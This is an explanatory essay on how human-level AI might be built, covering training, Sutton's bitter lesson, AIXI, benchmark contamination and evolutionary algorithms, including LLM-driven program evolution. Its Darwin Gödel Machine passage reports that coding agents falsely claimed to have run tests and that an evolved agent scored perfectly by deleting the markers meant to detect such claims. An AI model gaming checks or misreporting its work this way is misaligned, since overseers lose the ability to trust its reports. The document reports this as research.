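The engineers set the step size η, and the computer repeats the calculation over billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody enters a rule that Paris is a city or that verbs agree with their subjects. Parameter values that capture such regularities produce smaller errors, so training tends to arrive at them.

In a later stage called reinforcement learning, engineers choose tasks and a way to score the answers, such as running tests on code. Training then makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely. Finally, engineers write a harness, the software around the model that controls its tools and what it can remember.

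| Part of the system | People choose | Training finds |
|---|---|---|
| Network | kinds, number and size of layers | the values of the parameters, and so what each part of the network does |
| Objective | prediction error, tasks and scoring | ways to get a good score, including some that nobody intended |
| Data | which texts and tasks to include | the facts, grammar and skills that help with them |
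| Harness | tools, memory and limits | how the model uses them |

People supply most of the knowledge, because they wrote most of the training text, but they wrote it for other purposes. Unlike Cyc's team, they did not have to identify facts such as "horses have heads" and write them in logic.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that training was bound to overtake handwritten knowledge. He claims that AI researchers repeatedly build in what they know about a problem, which helps at first but then holds them back, and that the breakthrough eventually comes from general methods that can use more computing power, above all search and learning. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers who assume a fixed amount of computing power can do little to improve a system except add human knowledge,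 but within a few years far more computing power becomes available.

Sutton supports this with examples from four fields. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. About twenty years later, search also succeeded in Go, combined with learning from self-play. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, trained networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other features people had specified. He concludes that researchers should build agents that "can discover like we can" rather than ones that contain what people have already discovered.

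Genewein and colleagues object that giving a brute-force search more computing power fails in almost every realistic field, including chess. They attribute the gains to more efficient search. For example, if a player has about 30 legal moves at each turn, looking ten turns ahead means examining 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, final positions. Alpha–beta search skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. In the best case, it finds the same move by examining only about 49 million of these positions. If computers doubled in speed every two years, an equal gain from faster hardware would take about 47 years.

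Sutton could reply that alpha–beta search is itself a general method, since it works in many games. He also accepts that vision networks have a little structure built in, such as convolution. Much of his advice therefore still stands, but the objection shows that progress has needed human ingenuity as well as cheaper computers.

His evidence is also limited to problems that suited search and learning, such as games, which have a winner, and speech recognition, where engineers can compare the output with a transcript. The economist Brad DeLong asks where this set of problems ends (DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*), and suggests that finding methods for problems outside it may produce "a new and different Bitter Lesson". Tasks whose results take years to judge, such as running a company, plausibly fall outside it.

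### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter took the search for general methods to its limit. He defined an agent called AIXI completely in mathematics, without building in any knowledge of a particular field. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, describe how it would learn and act. In simplified form:

1. AIXI considers every program that could describe how its surroundings respond to its actions and what rewards follow.
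2. It gives a program of length ℓ bits the starting weight 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits longer has 1,024 times less weight.
3. After each observation, it discards the programs that predicted something else.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the remaining programs according to their weights.

Hutter and Shane Legg used the same idea to define a score for the intelligence of any agent π:

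Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable environment μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent π can expect there. An agent scores highly if it does well in many environments, and simple environments count for more. No agent can score higher than AIXI.

No computer could run AIXI, because discarding the right programs would require identifying which ones run for ever without producing anything, and no Turing machine can do that in every case. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues used an approximation of AIXI to learn a simplified version of *Pac-Man*, but brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for modest improvements. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately provide a way to build a modern engine.

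AIXI shows that intelligence can be defined precisely without reference to people or brains. On this definition, intelligence is a matter of degree, and the human level is not a natural stopping point. It is less clear that this is the right definition, because most computable environments are nothing like the world people live in. The definition also weights environments by program length, which depends on the programming language. If translating between two languages takes 1,000 bits, the weights they give to the same environment can differ by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

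Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large network to predict text is a rough, practical version of AIXI's method of prediction. They see this as some reason to think current methods could go far beyond human level, but say the argument is neither complete nor conclusive.

### What trained systems can do

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, tests how well a system learns something new. Each test is a turn-based game without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 0.18 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

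In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, which uses features OpenAI designed, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* had reported a similar effect for an earlier model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the gap between Astra's two scores.

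The lower score is better for comparing models, because it comes from a test that gives every company's model the same interface. But a person playing a game remembers what she was thinking a minute ago, so the higher score is relevant to what a machine can do. With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. It therefore needed less experience of the games than most people did, though it had far more prior training.

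ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. It points out that the games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

Mathematics provides a different kind of evidence. OpenAI says that its model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s. The conjecture is that in any network of points and lines that stays connected when any single line is removed, one can choose a collection of loops that together pass along every line exactly twice. Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time. They also mention a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers, written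 in a form that the program Lean can check step by step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

Models can also complete longer tasks than before. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. In March 2025, it estimated that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 80 per cent of the time on software tasks of about 15 minutes. By May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute cited about three hours for a preview of Mythos, though METR had revised its tasks since then. Some individual projects are much larger. Genewein and colleagues cite the conversion of Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. But a conversion starts with a working program to imitate, which most long projects lack.

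### Contaminated and flawed tests

Landgrebe and Smith think human-level AI is impossible because nobody can model the human mind, and they argue that benchmark scores do not show otherwise. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models scored nearly 80 per cent. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified results. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests that the solutions were in their training data.

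Memorised solutions make a model look better than it is, but some of the flawed tests make it look worse by rejecting correct programs. The auditors looked only at problems the model had trouble with, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark.

Landgrebe and Smith also point out that some commercial models could guess a hidden wrong option in a multiple-choice question, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the question before. They add that on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. They see these as cases of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. They accept that bad tests do not prove that the ability is absent.

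Their objection is strongest against public tests. When SWE-bench Pro, which uses unpublished code, was released, leading models scored about 23 per cent on it. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its problems were also harder, so contamination explains only part of the low scores.

ARC-AGI-3 partly tests Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that models will fail on constantly renewed tests that exclude their training material. ARC Prize reports Astra's scores on unpublished games, so the model could not have just memorised their solutions. However, OpenAI could have trained it on the public games or similar ones, and the unpublished games are not constantly renewed. Astra still had to work out unfamiliar rules, and its success counts against any claim that trained models can only repeat what they have seen.

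A newly solved mathematical problem avoids contamination more completely, because nobody had a solution to leak. It is therefore better evidence than a high score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems on which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98 per cent. OpenAI funded that benchmark and has had access to many of its problems. A company can still choose which successes to announce, so announced successes are weak evidence of how often its models fail.

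Landgrebe and Smith can reply that games with fixed rules and formal proofs are orderly systems, which they expect computers to handle. This reply is consistent with their theory, but they can then infer less from computers' failures on tests of the same kind. Their prediction now depends on how well computers do open-ended work with people and institutions, where fair tests are much harder to design.

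### LeCun and Marcus

Some critics think that human-level machines are possible but that language models will not lead to them. Yann LeCun, who helped to develop convolutional networks, argues that a system trained to predict text gains too little understanding of the physical world and cannot plan properly. He wants to train networks to predict how an abstract description of a scene will change, rather than every detail of the scene. His proposal is still design by training, but with a different architecture and objective.

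One of his arguments is that errors accumulate as an answer gets longer. If each token has an independent chance e of making an answer irretrievably wrong, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.001, that probability is 37 per cent for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.005 per cent for 10,000. The calculation is right, but its assumptions are doubtful. A model that notices a mistake can correct it, and current models often do better when they write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

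Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks language models lack stable knowledge, reliable reasoning and models of how the world works. In 2023, he and Lenat reported that ChatGPT answered that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Such examples go out of date quickly. ARC Prize found that Astra, a trained network, turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, recording where the objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take in what order. These are at least limited world models.

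Marcus could cite the same result in support of his main proposal of combining networks with explicit symbols and rules. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game and then added programs to handle combat and moving guards. The combined system reasons partly with symbols, as Marcus recommends. But the model wrote those programs itself for each game, whereas people had to write Cyc's rules.

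Neither critic has shown that training cannot reach human level, but today's models still have serious weaknesses. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning among them. Continual learning matters greatly when the standard covers virtually all cognitive tasks, because a person who retained nothing they learned after their first day would struggle in most jobs.

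## Evolving intelligence in a computer

An evolutionary algorithm produces many candidate solutions to a problem, scores them, and makes new candidates by altering and combining the better ones. Engineers who train a network have to fix its structure first, but an evolutionary algorithm can vary the structure too, and it needs only a score for each candidate. Natural selection produced human brains by a broadly similar process, so some researchers have hoped to reach human-level intelligence by running such a process on a computer.

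### A small example

The computer scientist Lee Spector, in *Intelligence Evolving*, evolves a formula for y = x³ − 0.2. The algorithm doesn't have this formula, only the correct value of y for ten values of x, from 0 to 0.9. It builds formulas from x, the number 0.1 and the four operations of arithmetic, as follows:

1. Create a population of random formulas.
2. Run each formula on the ten values of x and add up its errors.
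3. Choose parents, favouring formulas with small errors.
4. Make children from them. Mutation replaces a random part of a formula with a new random part, and recombination swaps parts between two formulas.
5. Return to step 2 with the children.

For example, a mutation that replaces the second x in x × x − 0.1 with x × x produces x × (x × x) − 0.1, which has the right shape but is 0.1 too high everywhere. The table gives the best formula, simplified, and its total error at four points in Spector's run.

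| Generation | Best formula | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1x² / (1 − x²) − 0.1 | 1.09 |
| 5 | x³ − 0.1x − 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 12 | x² − 0.2x − 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 22 | x³ − 0.2 | 0 |

The best formula had an x³ term in generation 5 but not in generation 12. The algorithm compares only total errors, so a formula of the wrong kind can beat one that is closer in form to the answer. Evolved programs also tend to be untidy. Before simplification, the formula from generation 12 had 51 symbols, including useless expressions such as 0.1 − 0.1. The final formula had nine symbols and made the missing 0.2 by subtracting 0.1 twice.

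Engineers have used the same method on harder problems. In 2004 Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and Derek Linden evolved an antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission. Spector evolved circuits for quantum computers and wrote in The Engineer that he could never have designed them himself. He supplied the ingredients, the measure of success and the programs for variation and selection.

### Evolution and gradient descent

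Each evaluation gives an evolutionary algorithm one number, the candidate's score. A bad score shows that the candidate is flawed but not which part is at fault. Gradient descent gets much more information from each evaluation, because backpropagation calculates how the error would respond to a small change in each parameter. This takes about three times as much computation as running the network once.

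This advantage grows with the number of parameters, N. Let g be the gradient, the list of the N responses. If Δ is a small change to the parameters, the error changes by approximately

g · Δ

A change of length r reduces the error most, by r|g|, when it points directly against the gradient g. A mutation of the same length in a random direction typically changes the error by only r|g|/√N, where N is the number of parameters, and half the time it increases the error. With 100 parameters, a typical mutation therefore has a tenth of the effect of a gradient step. With about 175 billion, as in GPT-3, it has about 1/420,000 of the effect. Keeping the best of a million mutants doesn't help much, because its effect will be only about five times the typical size.

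It is more efficient to combine the results of many mutations. In a method called evolution strategies, the computer makes n random changes ε₁, …, εₙ to the parameters θ, scales them by a small number σ, and weights each by the score F that it leads to:

estimated gradient = (1/nσ) Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

An evolution strategy generally needs about as many evaluations as the network has parameters to estimate the gradient accurately. But in 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI found that the method was competitive at reinforcement learning. With 1,440 processor cores, it taught a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes. On Atari games it needed three to ten times as much experience as a gradient method. The difference was this small partly because the gradient method also has to estimate its gradient from scores in reinforcement learning.

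In 2025 Xin Qiu and colleagues adjusted language models with billions of parameters using a population of only 30. Probably only a few kinds of change matter much to an extensively trained model, so large random changes of other kinds do little harm. The √N comparison is therefore a better guide to training a large network from scratch than to adjusting one that already works.

Evolution can also be used where no gradient exists. Backpropagation requires a small change in a parameter to cause a small change in the error, but deleting an instruction from a program isn't a small change and may crash it. Backpropagation also can't calculate the effect of a connection that the network doesn't have. Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen's NEAT, from 2002, starts with very simple networks and evolves both the connections and their strengths. Engineers can also use evolution to vary a network's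 structure and gradient descent to set its parameters.

### The cost of rerunning evolution

The argument from evolutionary algorithms requires computers that can match the natural selection that led to human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing power this would take, assuming that evolution did not depend on extraordinary luck. They leave out everything before nervous systems, and they count neurons because testing a candidate plausibly means simulating its brain.

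There are about 10¹⁹ insects in the world. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to cover other animals, which gives 10²⁵. People add almost nothing to this total, because fewer than ten million were alive before agriculture, with under 10¹⁸ neurons in all.

To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must run a billion times faster than life. It therefore needs 10²⁵ × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ times the computing power that simulates one neuron in real time. The result depends on the neuron model:

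| Neuron model | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS for the whole simulation | Total FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1–10 | 10³⁴–10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹–3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple neurons | 10³ | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | about 10⁶ | about 10⁴⁰ | about 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Many compartments per neuron | about 10⁹–10¹⁰ | about 10⁴³–10⁴⁴ | about 3 × 10⁵⁰–3 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS, and Bostrom repeated it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Only the upper figure follows from their inputs. At 10³¹ FLOPS, the computer could perform only one operation per neuron for every thousand seconds of the animal's life. Their least computationally demanding model needs at least one operation per neuron per second, so the lower figure should be about 10³⁴.

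The correction strengthens their conclusion that even a century of progress at the usual rate would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would multiply computing power by about 10¹⁵, bringing it to 10³¹ FLOPS. That is almost exactly their published minimum, but only a thousandth of the corrected one.

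Ajeya Cotra made a similar calculation in a 2020 report on when AI might transform the world. It was one of her several "biological anchors", which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI, describes as different ways to interpret how much computation went into "training" the human brain. Nuño Sempere quotes her reasoning in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022). Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was something like a nematode worm, performing the equivalent of 10⁴ FLOPS, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at once. Together they would perform 10²⁵ FLOPS, for a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons.

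The corrected minimum of 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP is only three times as large. Shulman and Bostrom's inputs also give 10²⁵ FLOPS if each of 10²⁵ neurons performs one operation per second, so the whole difference comes from their longer period of evolution. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because both figures depend on rough counts of tiny animals and a guess about how little computation each animal's brain does. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, puts Cotra's anchor at 10⁴⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times the figure in the passage Sempere quotes.

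The largest training run with a published estimate is xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though companies may have used more since then without saying so. Cotra's 10⁴¹ is 200 trillion times Grok 4's total, and the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range is about 6 × 10²⁴ times that total. Epoch AI also estimates that training Grok 4 emitted 154,000 tons of carbon dioxide, at 0.49 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, which implies about 310 gigawatt-hours of energy. It warns that its estimates for Grok 4 rest largely on vague company statements. But even if they were off by a factor of ten, 10⁴¹ FLOP at the same efficiency would take as much energy as the world now uses in tens of millions of years.

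### What engineers could save

Nobody would have to repeat natural selection with all its waste. Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which engineers could do better:

- Natural selection does not aim at intelligence. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often works against them.
- Animals that live in very dangerous surroundings die before learning can repay its cost.
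- Much of evolution's effort goes into traits unrelated to intelligence, such as the endless contest between immune systems and parasites.
- Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it makes no use of similarities between the effects of different mutations.
- A population can get stuck with a design that no small change improves. Engineers could notice this and adjust the search, or provide a series of intelligence tests that become gradually harder.

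Shulman and Bostrom think these savings could amount to many orders of magnitude, perhaps 5, 10 or 25, but they found no basis for saying how many. Nobody has evolved anything close to human intelligence by a more efficient method, so there is nothing to compare with natural selection.

Given this uncertainty, the computation required could be anything from impossible to trivial. Reducing Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP by five orders of magnitude would leave 10³⁶, two billion times Grok 4's total, while reducing it by ten would leave 20,000 times that total. Reducing it by 25 would leave 10¹⁶ FLOP, which one advanced AI chip can perform in about ten seconds. If that were enough, somebody would probably have evolved a human-level machine by accident, so a reduction of 25 orders of magnitude is hard to believe for an estimate as low as Cotra's. It is less implausible if the starting estimate is higher because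 each neuron needs a detailed simulation.

Sempere objects that Cotra counts only the computation in neurons. A neuron's activity depends on what the animal senses, so a simulation of evolution must also include the animal's surroundings, just as a program that learns Go needs a simulated board. He estimates that the video game *Minecraft* takes about 500 billion FLOPS, and notes that weather forecasters use a 60-petaFLOPS supercomputer to simulate the atmosphere alone. Suppose one *Minecraft* world could hold a thousand worms. Cotra's 10²¹ worms would need 10¹⁸ such worlds, which would take 50,000 times as much computation as the worms' neurons.

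Shulman and Bostrom expect the environment to matter less, because engineers could use an artificial one that favours abstract reasoning and problem-solving. They think a test could measure a candidate's competence in far fewer operations than simulating an animal's whole life would take. This might work, but someone would have to find an environment that takes little computation to run and still rewards the abilities that lead to general intelligence.

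Cotra estimated how much computation training would take if people's methods were only about as efficient as natural selection, and gave this possibility a weight of 10 per cent in her forecast. She did not propose to rerun evolution. Her evolutionary figure is an estimate of what would be sufficient, so engineers might need far less. It does show that simulating every ancestor's brain is not a practical way to evolve human-level intelligence.

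### Three experiments

Computer scientists have evolved useful and sometimes surprising things with much less computation. In 1990 Danny Hillis evolved sorting networks, which sort a list by a fixed sequence of comparisons. Each comparison swaps the items at two positions if they are in the wrong order. Milton Green had found a network in 1969 that sorts any 16 items with 60 comparisons, and Hillis wanted to see how close evolution could get. He started all his networks with the 32 comparisons that most of the best networks known shared, so the algorithm had to find only the rest.

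A network that correctly sorts every list of 16 zeros and ones can sort any 16 items, but there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such lists to test. When Hillis scored the networks on a sample of lists, the population settled on networks that sorted most of them, and the best correct network needed 65 comparisons. He then also evolved the tests, small sets of lists he called parasites, which scored well if they exposed mistakes in the networks. Whenever many networks shared a weakness, tests that exploited it spread, and networks without it survived. This version produced a network with 61 comparisons, one more than Green's.

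The parasites helped by keeping the population from settling on one flawed design and by concentrating computing time on informative tests. But Hillis's algorithm produced programs that were hard to understand. In *Technology Design or Evolution?* (MIT Technology Review, 2006), the investor Steve Jurvetson cites a sorting program Hillis evolved that worked well although its code was "inscrutable and mysterious".

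In 2003, Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues used a program called Avida to study how complex features evolve. Avida contains a population of small programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for space. The researchers gave extra processing time to programs that performed any of nine logical functions on pairs of numbers, with larger rewards for harder functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two numbers bit by bit and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The programs had only one logical instruction, NAND, so they had to build EQU by combining several NAND operations in the right order.

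EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers also rewarded simpler functions, and in none of 50 when they rewarded EQU alone. In other experiments, EQU still evolved when they withheld the reward for any one simpler function, so no single one was essential. But without any rewards for simpler functions, a program with half the instructions needed for EQU copied itself no faster than a program with none.

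In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced, the first program to perform EQU came 111 steps after the original ancestor. Of these steps, 45 were beneficial, 48 made no difference and 18 were harmful. One of the most harmful came immediately before EQU appeared, and EQU depended on it, so an algorithm that accepted only improvements would not have taken this route.

In both experiments, progress depended on how the researchers scored partial success. In Avida they knew which simpler functions lead towards EQU. Nobody has a comparable list for human intelligence, although the history of animal brains provides some hints.

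AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google published in 2020, came closer to evolving intelligence because it evolved methods of learning. Each candidate was a program with three parts, one to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from examples. The programs began empty, and mutations added, removed or changed instructions built from 65 basic mathematical operations. At each step, the algorithm copied and mutated the best program in a small random sample, and removed the oldest program in the population. Good programs could be as rare as one in 10¹² on some tasks, so random search had little chance of finding them.

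AutoML-Zero evolved small two-layer neural networks and the instructions for training them by gradient descent. It then improved them with techniques researchers already knew, such as adding noise to the inputs and averaging the parameters over time. In telling apart pairs of categories from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, its best program was right 84.1 per cent of the time, compared with 82.2 per cent for a conventional two-layer network. Evolution had produced gradient descent as a way to learn, much as natural selection produced brains that learn within an animal's lifetime. But the programs were tiny by the standards of 2020, and the researchers had chosen their three-part form and the tasks.

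### Language models as a source of variation

Most random changes to a working program break it, but a language model trained on a great deal of human code can suggest changes that usually run and are sometimes clever. FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in January 2024, used a language model in this way. *LabBook* (2026) explains that FunSearch keeps high-scoring programs in several separate groups, or islands, and uses them to prompt the model for new ones. A program that gives every candidate an automatic score takes the place of the environment.

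DeepMind's AlphaEvolve followed in 2025. According to *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), the system keeps a population of programs, uses language models to modify them, scores the results, and returns the best to the population for further changes. The models' parameters stay the same. FunSearch evolved short functions, whereas AlphaEvolve can modify whole collections of code in several programming languages.

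DeepMind's best-known result with AlphaEvolve is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to any of these problems.

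Other groups have since produced many variants. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites AdaEvolve from February 2026, CodeEvolve and EvoX from March, and programs that apply the idea to low-level code for AI chips. According to *LabBook*, the newer systems mostly change how the search chooses parents, preserves variety or divides its computing budget, and some adapt the search strategy as they run. The work on Zarankiewicz numbers used an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve to look for grids with as many ones as possible but no forbidden block of ones.

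It is unclear how much the evolutionary part contributes. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records for fitting circles into a container, at a cost of $28. Its program makes one call to a language model at a time and has no database of earlier programs to draw on. It still uses variation and selection, but with a population of one. It keeps the best solution so far, tries to improve it, and detects when progress stops.

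*The Little Scientist* (2026) goes further and asks the model to predict why each change should help before testing it. The model then receives detailed results for each case as well as a score, so it can reason about what went wrong. This search reached a top-ranked result with 2,100 calls to the model, whereas FunSearch generated two million programs, for $800 to $1,400, to solve a single instance of one of its problems. The two searches worked on different problems, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better, but they are consistent with Turing's hope that an experimenter could outpace natural selection. However, each step of this search has to wait for the one before, while an evolutionary algorithm can test thousands of candidates at once.

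The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the idea to coding agents, programs that use a language model to write software. As *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) notes, it started with one simple agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that could only run commands and edit files. The agent proposed changes to its own code, and each modified agent that still worked joined an archive. The system chose later parents from the whole archive, favouring agents that scored well and had few offspring. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. The system did worse when it kept no archive or when the agent making the changes stayed fixed.

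The gains came from changes to the harness, such as better tools for viewing and editing files, and making several attempts and choosing between them. The language model itself did not improve. In one experiment, the researchers wanted agents to stop claiming to have run tests when they had not. Evolution produced an agent that got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect these false claims.

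Two later systems address other limitations. An agent with a mediocre score may still have excellent descendants, so the Huxley–Gödel Machine evaluates agents by their whole line of descent, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that the Darwin Gödel Machine decides what to improve using a procedure that people wrote for coding and that the machine cannot change. Hyperagents can rewrite this procedure too, which might let the system improve at tasks other than coding.

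In all these systems, the variations come from a language model trained by gradient descent on human work. Their successes are good evidence that variation and selection can improve on a language model's first attempt, but they are little evidence of what evolution could achieve from a random start.

### Why artificial evolution runs out of novelty

Life on Earth has produced new kinds of organism for billions of years, but artificial evolution usually produces a burst of novelty and then only minor variations. Researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers, call the ability to keep producing novelty indefinitely "open-endedness". *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the term to these researchers' attempts to reproduce the unbounded novelty of biological evolution.

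The ecologist Tom Ray made an early attempt around 1990 with a system called Tierra. He wrote a self-copying program of 80 instructions and let it multiply and mutate in a computer's memory, with no measure of success except survival. Parasites only 45 instructions long soon appeared, which reproduced by using their neighbours' copying code. Some hosts became resistant, and others evolved to exploit the parasites. But later runs did not lead to ever more complex organisms. In 1998 Mark Bedau and colleagues compared other artificial systems with the fossil record, and found a continuing growth of new adaptations only in the fossils.

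Researchers disagree about why this happens, but several causes are plausible. If the environment offers a fixed set of rewards, selection has nothing new to favour once the population has collected them all. Avida, for instance, rewarded nine functions. In Tierra, shorter programs copied themselves faster, so extra instructions were a disadvantage unless their benefit immediately outweighed the slower copying. Populations also tend to become uniform as the descendants of one successful candidate take over. In nature, organisms create opportunities for others. Trees, for example, provide homes for insects, which are food for birds. An artificial world may be too small or too simple for such chains to continue.

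One remedy is to reward candidates for being different. In novelty search, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley scored simulated robots in a maze by how far their final positions were from those of earlier robots, ignoring how close they came to the exit. In a maze with dead ends that led close to the exit, novelty search found a way out in 39 of 40 runs. Rewarding robots for getting closer to the exit succeeded in only 3, because the robots gathered in the dead ends. But novelty search worked because the maze had a limited number of places to go. In a space as large as that of all possible programs, it could keep producing different but useless programs forever.

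A second approach lets the problems evolve along with the solutions, as Hillis's parasites did. In POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues at Uber presented in 2019, an algorithm generates obstacle courses for simulated walkers and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. Walkers can transfer from one course to another, and some eventually crossed courses that the researchers could not train a walker to cross directly. The first version gradually ran out of new courses because it could vary only a few features, such as gaps and stumps. Wang and colleagues then gave it a way to describe more varied terrain, and it kept producing new courses for as long as they ran it.

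More recent projects use language models to fill gaps in earlier systems. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes how Evolution through Large Models uses a model trained on code to generate mutations, while OMNI and OMNI-EPIC use models to judge what people would find interesting. OMNI-EPIC also uses a model to write the code for new tasks. Judging interest avoids the difficulty with novelty search, because a model can reject a task that is new but pointless. It may also limit the search to things that resemble what people have already found interesting.

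Evolving a human-level machine would require a long enough series of challenges, each within reach of a population that had mastered the one before, but not endless novelty. Engineers can write the series by hand if they already know the intermediate steps, as Lenski and colleagues did for EQU. An open-ended system would have to generate the series itself, and no existing system has generated challenges that led from simple programs to anything like general human abilities.

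## The claim that intelligence can be evolved but not designed

Some researchers think people will have to evolve a human-level machine because they will never manage to design one. Danny Hillis, who evolved the sorting networks described earlier, says in Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* that people know only two ways to make extremely complicated things, engineering and evolution, and that "of the two, evolution will make the more complex". Arend Hintze, who evolves simulated brains at Michigan State University, writes in *Evolving our way to artificial intelligence* (Hintze, 2016) that "we can't engineer what we can't define", under the heading "Intelligence is evolved, not engineered".

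Hillis's claim is about what people can build and how quickly, and he doesn't claim that designing a mind is impossible in principle. In *Close to the Singularity* (1995), he holds that the brain does nothing a universal computer couldn't do. He thinks people could engineer each piece of intelligence, but that it would take three hundred years, and he wanted to finish in his lifetime.

### Three readings of the claim

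"Evolved, not designed" can mean at least three things:

- Nobody can write out a human-level mind by hand.
- People can find one only by some automated search, which could be gradient descent.
- The search has to be Darwinian, with a population of candidates, random variation and selection.

Each reading implies the ones above it, but each needs different evidence. The long struggle to give Cyc common sense and the examples in Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* both suggest that writing a mind by hand is hopeless, or at least very slow. Neither shows that automated search must be Darwinian, because the systems that overtook handwritten ones relied heavily on gradient descent. The success of trained networks is good evidence that automated search helps, but it counts against the need for Darwinian selection, since these networks acquired language and mathematical ability without it.

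The main evidence that intelligence can be evolved but not designed is that natural selection produced the only known human-level intelligence. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, calls natural selection the only known natural mechanism that can produce functional complexity. But people also produce it, in jet engines for example, so the lack of another known natural mechanism doesn't show that engineers have no other method.

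The philosopher Oisin Deery argues more directly, in *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, that people cannot currently build systems that are intelligent in anything like the way evolved species are. He says a species' survival needs shape its intelligence, and that engineers would have to give an artificial system an equivalent of those needs, which he thinks they can't do. His conclusion concerns the kind of intelligence a machine has rather than its level, so it could hold even for a machine that performed every task as well as a person.

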